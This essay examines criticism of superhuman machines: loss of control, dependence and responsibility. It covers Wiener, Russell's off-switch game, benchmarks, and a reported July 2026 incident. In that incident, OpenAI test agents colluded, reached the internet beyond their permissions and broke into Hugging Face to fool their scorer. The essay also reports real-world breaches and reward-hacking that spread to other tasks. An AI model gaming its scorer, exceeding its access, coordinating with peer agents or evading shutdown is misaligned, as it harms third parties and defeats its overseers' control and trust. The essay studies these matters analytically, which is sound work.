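# Criticism of Machines and Robots That Surpass Human Intelligence: Control, Dependence and Responsibility

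## What the criticism says and what machines now do better than people

Since at least the 1860s, critics have objected to the prospect of machines that outdo people at thinking as well as at lifting and weaving. Their objections cover both software, such as the chatbots and coding systems of the 2020s, and robots, which sense and move in the physical world. Critics repeatedly charge that people lose the power to correct a machine that is better than they are, that people and institutions come to depend on it, and that nobody is clearly responsible for its decisions when it does harm.

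### The three charges and how they connect

People can lose control of a machine even if it never revolts. Engineers build or train a machine to achieve an objective, but the objective they specify may differ from what they wanted. With a weak machine the difference does little damage, because somebody notices and steps in. This safeguard is usually called human oversight, in which a person monitors the machine and can correct, override or stop it. It works only if that person can tell a bad decision from a good one in time to act, which gets harder as the machine becomes better than its supervisor at predicting consequences. Oversight is also harder with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The supervisor has to follow a long chain of actions instead of checking a single answer.

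Dependence means that a person or institution could no longer do the task acceptably without the machine. It usually comes about through deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because the machine does the work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes the decline harder to notice. Some critics would object even to a machine that never made mistakes, because they care about agency, a person's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them effectively. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that people should make certain judgements themselves, however well a computer might make them.

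The criticism about responsibility concerns both moral responsibility and legal liability, which do not always coincide. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held morally responsible. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment for a harm, and the law can impose it on a company that did nothing blameworthy.

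Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans. While the program is mediocre, the radiologists read every scan themselves and use it as a second opinion. Then it improves until a radiologist who overrules it is usually wrong. Deferring to it is now sensible, and to save money the hospital hires fewer radiologists and gives each of them more scans. Ten years later, the remaining radiologists have read few difficult scans unaided and are poorly prepared to catch the program's rare mistakes. When one of those mistakes kills a patient, the radiologist can say she followed a program that was usually right, the hospital can say it bought the best product, and the maker can say a doctor signed the report. Nobody was careless, and each step followed from the program being good, so better engineering does not obviously answer this criticism as it would answer a complaint about shoddy software.

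Machines can surpass people without people losing control. Chess programs have outclassed every human player for about two decades, and this has caused no loss of control because nobody has given a chess program anything to run. The harm also requires delegation, which can happen even when the machine is worse than the people it replaces. For example, a firm may hand its customer letters to a machine that writes worse than its staff did, simply because the machine is cheap.

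### From Butler to Good

The novelist Samuel Butler set the pattern for later criticism in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He wrote that people were making their own successors and becoming more subservient to them every day.

Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, and the play's success spread the word around the world. He wrote it in 1920, and it was staged in Prague early in 1921. Čapek's robots are made of an artificial substance that behaves like living matter, not metal. The factory's general manager says they have "an enormously developed intelligence" but no soul. One robot, Radius, refuses to work or to have a master. He argues that people are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing except give orders.

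The play's less famous lines are closer to the modern argument. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. A scientist at the factory explains that nobody dares call for a halt because it is "more convenient to get your work done by the Robots." After robot soldiers massacre civilians, the manager's wife defends him by saying that he cannot know what buyers will do with the robots and must send them when an order comes. The manager's first act on stage is to dictate a letter disclaiming responsibility for robots that spoiled in transit. The play raises all three charges, about control, dependence and responsibility, and the human beings do most of the damage. Čapek apparently intended this. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a web page on the play, quotes his reply to critics who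 had focused on the machines, in which he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that one should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, put the worry in technical terms in 1960.

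In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described how machines could leave human intelligence far behind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

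People who quote the passage tend to omit that last clause. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the sentence just before it. Without the clause, Good seems purely enthusiastic. He did want such a machine, and his abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. But he made the whole benefit conditional on control, and he offered no argument that this condition would be met.

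### One task, or nearly all of them

Good's definition is about breadth, and breadth is where much of the public argument goes wrong. Superhuman performance means doing a given task better than the best people, and it implies nothing about other tasks. A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms people in nearly every intellectual task. (Good asked for all of them.)

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Both results were historic, but neither machine could play cards. The wins did not show that machines were about to surpass people in general, and for years that was a fair reply to anyone who thought they did.

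The reply that each machine excels at only one task has less force now, because the leading systems in 2026 are general. A single model proves theorems, writes software and learns games its developers never showed it. It is still a mistake to infer superintelligence from one high score, but the same model can now score highly on different tasks.

Many announcements that a machine has beaten "humans" compare it with the median person or the average driver rather than the best. This looser standard is often mistaken for the strict one, and the difference matters for nearly every figure below.

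### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, most of them secret, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for a successor, GPT-5.4 Pro. Later scores are not directly comparable because Epoch AI released a revised version on 12 June 2026, which has 43 Tier 4 problems according to systems-analysis.ru.

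OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models have seen the answers. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce, though Epoch does not regard the difference as statistically significant. This result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but is weaker evidence about later models and about scores on the revised set.

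GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, solved only two of the 68 problems (3%) in *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom. The problems are conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. To score on a problem, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, on a budget of $300. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, a method that Epoch AI itself calls highly subjective.

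That 3% is a low score, and it shows that open mathematics has not become routine for machines, since nearly all of these problems were beyond the machine on that budget. But the list included only problems that no mathematician had solved, so the human score was zero by construction. The machine solved two of them for a few hundred dollars each.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player can work out an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives the player small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline results for the same model on the same private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

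The gap comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, passes on its moves and determines what it retains from one turn to the next. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retains only the visible notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the system condenses the record when it grows too long, a step called compaction. Changing the harness has a larger effect than increasing the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result. OpenAI reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

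Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, took the first figure from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The outlet admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same error. The 62.7% figure is the one to use for ranking one company's model against another's, but the 99.9% is arguably more relevant to the critics' argument, because a business that puts an agent to work has no reason to switch its memory off.

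The published comparison does not establish that this performance is superhuman on the strict definition. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and took as its human baseline the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That beats a typical successful player, but not necessarily the best ones. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep their lead in this respect, supposing that a machine might eventually solve the games but would need far more trial and error.

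### Robots with bodies

None of this transfers automatically to machines that have to move. Software can play a million games overnight and lose most of them without damaging anything, but a robot learning to handle plates can break one each time it makes a mistake. Physical harm also tends to happen too quickly for a supervisor to read a log first.

Driving is the strongest case for the robots. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compared its cars' first fifty-odd million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to early 2025, with human driving in the same cities. It found that its cars had well under half as many injury crashes per mile, with an especially large difference at junctions. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, which is a reason for some caution.

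Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its true death rate at about 3/*n*. Setting this equal to the American rate gives *n* = 250 million. A company therefore needs about that many miles without a fatal crash before the record alone shows that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and any death raises the requirement. The human benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Beating it would save lives, which is surely what matters for policy, but it does not make the car better than the best drivers.

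The clearest result in sport comes from drone racing, but it is narrow. Researchers at the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that Swift, a small self-flying drone, had won most of its races against three champion human pilots. Swift flew a fixed course that it had practised at length in simulation. It had not learned to recover from a collision, which human pilots do routinely.

Surgery is less automated than it looks, since the robots common in operating theatres move as a surgeon's hands direct them. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal by itself. The robot succeeded, but more slowly than a surgeon would have. The organs came from dead pigs, so the test did not involve bleeding or movement from a patient's breathing.

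Housework was the weakest of the four areas in 2025, because kitchens, unlike chessboards, differ from one another. When the company 1X opened orders that autumn for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, it planned to have an employee steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. This is a sensible stopgap, but a customer watching the robot fold a shirt may not know whether a machine or a person is controlling it, which is a small domestic example of the third charge.

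### What a high average can hide

In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A sober, attentive driver seldom makes that mistake, and it had not shown up in the crash statistics. The best-studied example of this kind of failure comes from Go.

KataGo is a freely available Go program that, at full strength, beats any professional. In 2022 a group of researchers trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won nearly all of their games. The second program was not good at Go, and amateurs could beat it easily, but it had found a type of position that KataGo misjudges. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human player sees the danger many moves ahead, but KataGo keeps treating the ring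 as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and won almost every game in which he used it, without computer help during play.

A program can be stronger than every professional and still lose like that because its rating is an average over the games that people and programs normally play. Suppose the fatal ring arises once in 100,000 ordinary games and the program loses every time. Its measured win rate falls by a thousandth of a percentage point, which no test would detect. But an opponent who knows about the ring can bring it about in almost every game, so the average doesn't predict how the program will do against that opponent. Safety engineers draw the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance, and a machine's average performance can improve for years without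 any improvement in its worst case.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a replacement neural network of a different design. The defences helped against the attacks they were built for, but none held against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The replacement network shared the weakness, which counts against the guess that it came from the way KataGo's type of network processes a board, piece by neighbouring piece.

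Every copy of a program has the same blind spots. A hospital that runs a single program on all its scans gets the same mistake in every department, and running the program again does not help. People have blind spots too, but these differ from one person to the next, so a second opinion often catches what the first missed. In KataGo's defence, the researchers needed a great many practice games against it to find this blind spot, and an ordinary player might never have found it.

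### Whether any system deserves the name

The argument over labels in the autumn of 2026 has mostly been about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's 99.9% on its test a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI, although the score looked like proof to some. The test consists of small games, each with fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas most of what people do for a living has none of those features.

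Part of the disagreement is about what to count as the machine. The Next Web complained that software around the model had produced the famous number. ARC Prize similarly says that a future AGI ought to manage under the Standard harness, with only its own notes to go on. One might object that nobody judges a surveyor without her instruments, and that companies deploy the model together with its memory and tools. I find no principled way to settle this in the abstract, because the answer depends on whether one wants to understand the model or predict what it will do in an office.

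Superintelligence, in the sense of outperforming people at nearly every intellectual task, is a further step that no published result establishes. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its general index. Solving two problems out of 68 is a remarkable research record for a machine, but it does not amount to mastery of mathematics, let alone of other fields. There is also no agreed list of the tasks that "nearly every" covers, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each interpret the same scores as support for their view.

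The critics don't need to settle that argument. Good's intelligence explosion and the fear that humanity as a whole might lose control both require a machine that surpasses people across the board, or at least at designing machines. Dependence and unclear responsibility can arise with a much narrower machine, such as the hospital's program, which can only read scans.

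## Why a more capable machine may be hard to correct

The criticism that people will lose control of their machines rests on a four-step argument. First, people give a machine an objective. Second, the objective omits something they care about, because nobody can write down everything they care about. Third, a more capable machine finds more ways to reach the objective, including ways nobody foresaw, and some of these damage what the objective omits. Fourth, being stopped counts as failure under the objective, because a stopped machine cannot reach it. People have disputed this argument since 1960, when much of the evidence came from a program that played checkers.

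### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener set out most of these steps in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. A newspaper clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* is headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", which is unfair to him. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the text that *Science* printed the following May, is mostly about time.

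Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they might understand it too late. If a machine works faster than its makers can follow, they may grasp what it was doing only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. He gave the example of driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver has had time to react. A supervisor with an off switch also needs timely information about what the machine is doing. Wiener compared a supervisor without it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his limbs send no reliable signal of where they are.

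Delay does little harm if the machine is pursuing the right goal, so Wiener turned to the choice of goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to run a push-button war has to learn from war games, because the real wars needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It will learn to win by the games' scoring rules, and if those rules differ from what the country wants, it may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

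Wiener also thought that usefulness conflicts with obedience. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, and he argued that nobody can have both completely.

Wiener cited IBM's checkers program as evidence that machines could already escape their makers' full control. After ten to twenty hours of learning, it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, unless it malfunctions. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

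Samuel was right that his program had no will, but a bottle factory can ruin its owner without having one. His remark about subsidiary intentions arguably supports Wiener, because a programmer's intention to make as many bottles as possible may well lead to a subsidiary intention to keep the line running when someone tries to stop it. A programmer can also know every rule in a program without foreseeing what it will do, as Samuel found when his own program beat him. His position is harder to hold today because developers shape AI systems mainly by training them on examples and rewards, and nobody writes out the rules that result.

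Two decades later, Samuel had not changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable judgment in 1981, but the record up to then was only a weak test of Wiener's warning, because people could still follow and interrupt most of what computers did.

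### Midas and the gorillas

Many people now know this argument through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He illustrates it with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The god granted the wish exactly as stated, but Midas had not made an exception for food. A less powerful god would have done him less harm. Likewise, making a machine with a faulty objective more capable can make the result worse, because the machine pursues that objective more effectively. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (*Scientific American*, 2016), Russell gives the example of a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it does not recognize that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

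Russell's gorilla comparison concerns who holds power once machines are more intelligent than people. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. He remarks that if gorillas had created human beings by accident, they would probably now wish they had not. The comparison shows how badly the less intelligent party can fare, though not that it must. Unlike gorillas, people can design the more intelligent party, test it first and keep an off switch, so a great deal depends on whether the switch keeps working.

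Russell argues that a capable machine may resist being switched off. He imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It does not fear death, but it cannot fetch coffee if someone has turned it off, so disabling its off switch improves its chances of success. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued more generally in 2008 that almost any objective gives a capable machine a reason to keep running. Some researchers propose isolating such machines so that they can answer questions but not act on the world. Russell replies that nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans.

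His own remedy is a machine that aims only at what people value, starts out uncertain what that is, and learns from the choices people make. This machine has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch is probably preventing something she would not want.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) tests the idea in a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can announce the action and wait, so that she can veto it by pressing the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain whether the action will help or harm her.

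Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to an action being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits, and the person overseeing it never makes a mistake, the person allows a good action and switches the robot off before a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does better by its own objective when it leaves the off switch alone.

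People make mistakes, so suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The person then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*. This exceeds 1 when *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so even a supervisor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is worth consulting.

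If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Waiting is then better only if *e* is below about 0.02. The robot therefore no longer gains by waiting for a person who is right 95 times in 100, even though that person is as reliable as before.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Suppose the action brings a gain *g* with probability *p* and otherwise a harm *h*, the person errs with probability *e*, and acting at once is better than doing nothing. Waiting then prevents an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*h*(1 − *e*) and blocks an expected benefit of *pge*. The robot should wait if the harm prevented exceeds the benefit blocked, which is true when *e* is below (1 − *p*)*h* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*h*). This limit shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the extreme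 case, a robot that is certain what the person wants has reason to defer only if the person never errs.

They also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its incentive to wait is *σ*²E[*π*′] − |*μ*|Pr(*C*). E[*π*′] measures how much more readily the person lets an action proceed as its true value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person judges well, and less when it has a strong opinion that she is likely to overrule.

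Sometimes a robot should act without letting a human stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot relies on its own probability estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the supervisor wrongly allows or blocks an action one time in ten. If the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99, it calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for the supervisor's decision is worth 8.89, so it acts. If the true chance is 0.7, acting is worth only 1 and waiting is worth 5.7, so the robot should have waited.

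A very capable machine may grow more confident after a long run of successes, and its supervisor may make more errors as its plans become harder for her to judge. Either change makes it less likely that the machine has a reason to wait for her. Such a record justifies confidence on average, but KataGo had one too, and it kept treating its doomed ring of stones as safe.

The reassuring half of the result depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim at the person's benefit and be uncertain what that benefit is. A robot with a fixed objective, like the coffee fetcher, gains nothing by letting her veto its actions. Her decision to allow or stop an action must also depend on the action's value to her. If she presses the switch at random, the robot never does better by waiting for her decision than by choosing for itself. The model also assumes that she understands what the robot is proposing.

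The model also assigns no loss to delay, which was Wiener's main concern. With the odds at 0.7, a robot with a perfect supervisor would accept a loss of up to 6 from delay. At 0.99 it would accept no more than 0.2. The robot in the model can also learn about the person's wishes only through the veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. The arithmetic above is harsher than theirs in one respect, because it uses one error rate for every decision, whereas in their version people err mostly when little is at stake.

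Designers cannot simply make machines doubt themselves more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which the robot needs enough doubt to have a strong reason to obey but not so much that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. An earlier attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues adjusted the robot's objective so that it would accept the off switch. At best, this produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off.

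### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, and 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards it applies for customers because it wanted to know what they were capable of.

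Some OpenAI agents, when they could not solve their tasks, did not give up but found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack gathered pace joined in.

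Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August account still calls looking up solutions a primary driver.

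Most of this fits the critics' argument. The objective was a score that took no account of other people's property, and the agents pursued it in a way OpenAI had not foreseen. As for stopping, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, drawing on a report by Fortune, describes an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that admitted it could not solve a task received the same failing mark as an agent caught cheating. An agent that cannot solve the task therefore has a higher expected score if it cheats, as long as there is any chance of getting away with it. Knox considers this probably one of the causes. OpenAI found another cause in its training records. Attempts at complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had reinforced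 them.

The story of Midas, who overlooked his food, fits these agents less well. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". A few refused and left. One paused after noting that nobody had asked it to attack a real company, then resumed when another agent posted the word "GO", which it took for authorisation. The off-switch game assumes that the robot knows whose veto counts, and this agent evidently did not.

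The evidence for self-preservation is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some of these ended their own runs by doing so. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were usually trying to deceive the scorer. Yet hundreds of agents were working on the same project and could continue from one another's notes, so switching off any one of them would have achieved little.

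People were slow to intervene, as Wiener had feared, but only partly because the machines were fast. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know the message board existed. Their staff cleaned up the affected system, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The company had a monitoring system that reads its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before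 the breach.

OpenAI then quarantined the main model, an internal one never intended for release, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run, which its later post *Path to Astra* says it restarted on 28 August. Financiarul reports that in the autumn OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems, and suspended training of its most advanced systems. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved. This would address Wiener's worry that humans react too slowly, but the shutdown would then depend on another machine.

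Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The public record may well be incomplete. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in and alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026).

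### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, thinks this worry projects human nature onto machines. In his view, people evolved to want to survive and dominate, and a machine will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, citing a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert, answer this objection with Omohundro's argument and the coffee robot. A machine with no wish to live may still have a reason to keep running if it has a job to finish.

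That reply works for a machine that plans ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal. Whether a trained language model is such a machine is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously but accepts that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. The July agents support LeCun's view insofar as some of them sacrificed their own runs. They also did their damage without any drive to dominate. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". LeCun proposes building guardrails into a machine's objective, but this helps only if the designers think of the right ones, which Midas failed to do when he made his wish.

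In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends less on how intelligent a machine is than on how much power people give it. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In their view, a machine so literal-minded that it would wreck a business to meet an output target would show this fault in small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with a large one. When machines take on serious work, people can control them with ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, without having to perfect the machines' objectives.

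The July incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI found afterwards that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. It also estimated that ordinary monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. But OpenAI had not given these agents internet access, and they obtained it anyway, so they had more power than people had granted them. The faults also appeared early, in May, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and the company continued testing.

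A narrower objection is that badly built tests produced some of these incidents. If an agent is told to attack a practice target and a faulty setup connects it to a real company, it may simply be following its instructions against the wrong target. Anthropic's misconfigured tests may include cases like this. OpenAI's test also had serious faults, since many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. But OpenAI's agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. A flawed test is also one way an objective comes to omit something, so it fits the critics' argument.

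Bad habits learned in such tests may also carry over to other tasks. Financiarul describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts instead of doing the real work. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment.

None of this shows how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the records of the July attack are incomplete and that the investigators relied partly on AI agents to read them. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told an audience in November that he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero, even though his company was the victim of the attack. Exame rightly calls this a personal judgement, since the investigation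 produced no rate of risk that could confirm or refute it.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words such as "rogue" turn attention away from the company's design and management decisions, and that investigators who adopt them risk making the company's defence for it. People at OpenAI did decide to run the tests with reduced safeguards and to resume them after the July cleanup. But if the model had been too weak to find its way out, those decisions would have led, at worst, to a low score.

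## How much a human check adds when the machine is better

Companies and regulators often respond to worries about control by having a person review the machine's decisions, with the power to veto them. In the off-switch game, the machine had reason to accept a veto as long as the person judged well enough. Whether the veto improves the decisions depends on how often the machine is right and which of its answers the person rejects.

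### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *p*. A person reviews each answer and can reverse it. She reverses a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. Her review adds (1 − *p*)*d* to the share of correct decisions and subtracts *pf*, so it helps only if (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pf*.

Dividing both sides gives *d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*). If the machine is right 60% of the time, the person has to be more than one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy she has to be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

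Suppose the hospital's program reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. The radiologist catches 30 of the 50 mistakes, but she also reverses 5% of the correct readings, or about 48, so the hospital would have had fewer errors without her. If she had reversed only 2% of the correct readings, or 19, her check would have reduced the number of errors by 11. She catches the same number of mistakes in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often she reverses a correct reading.

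If a hospital reviewer always replaces the program's verdict with her own, the final accuracy is hers. If she is right 90% of the time and the program 95%, her review lowers the hospital's accuracy from 95% to 90%. A less accurate reviewer can still improve the results, but only by deferring to the program most of the time and overriding it when she has a specific reason, such as a fact about the patient that the program never received.

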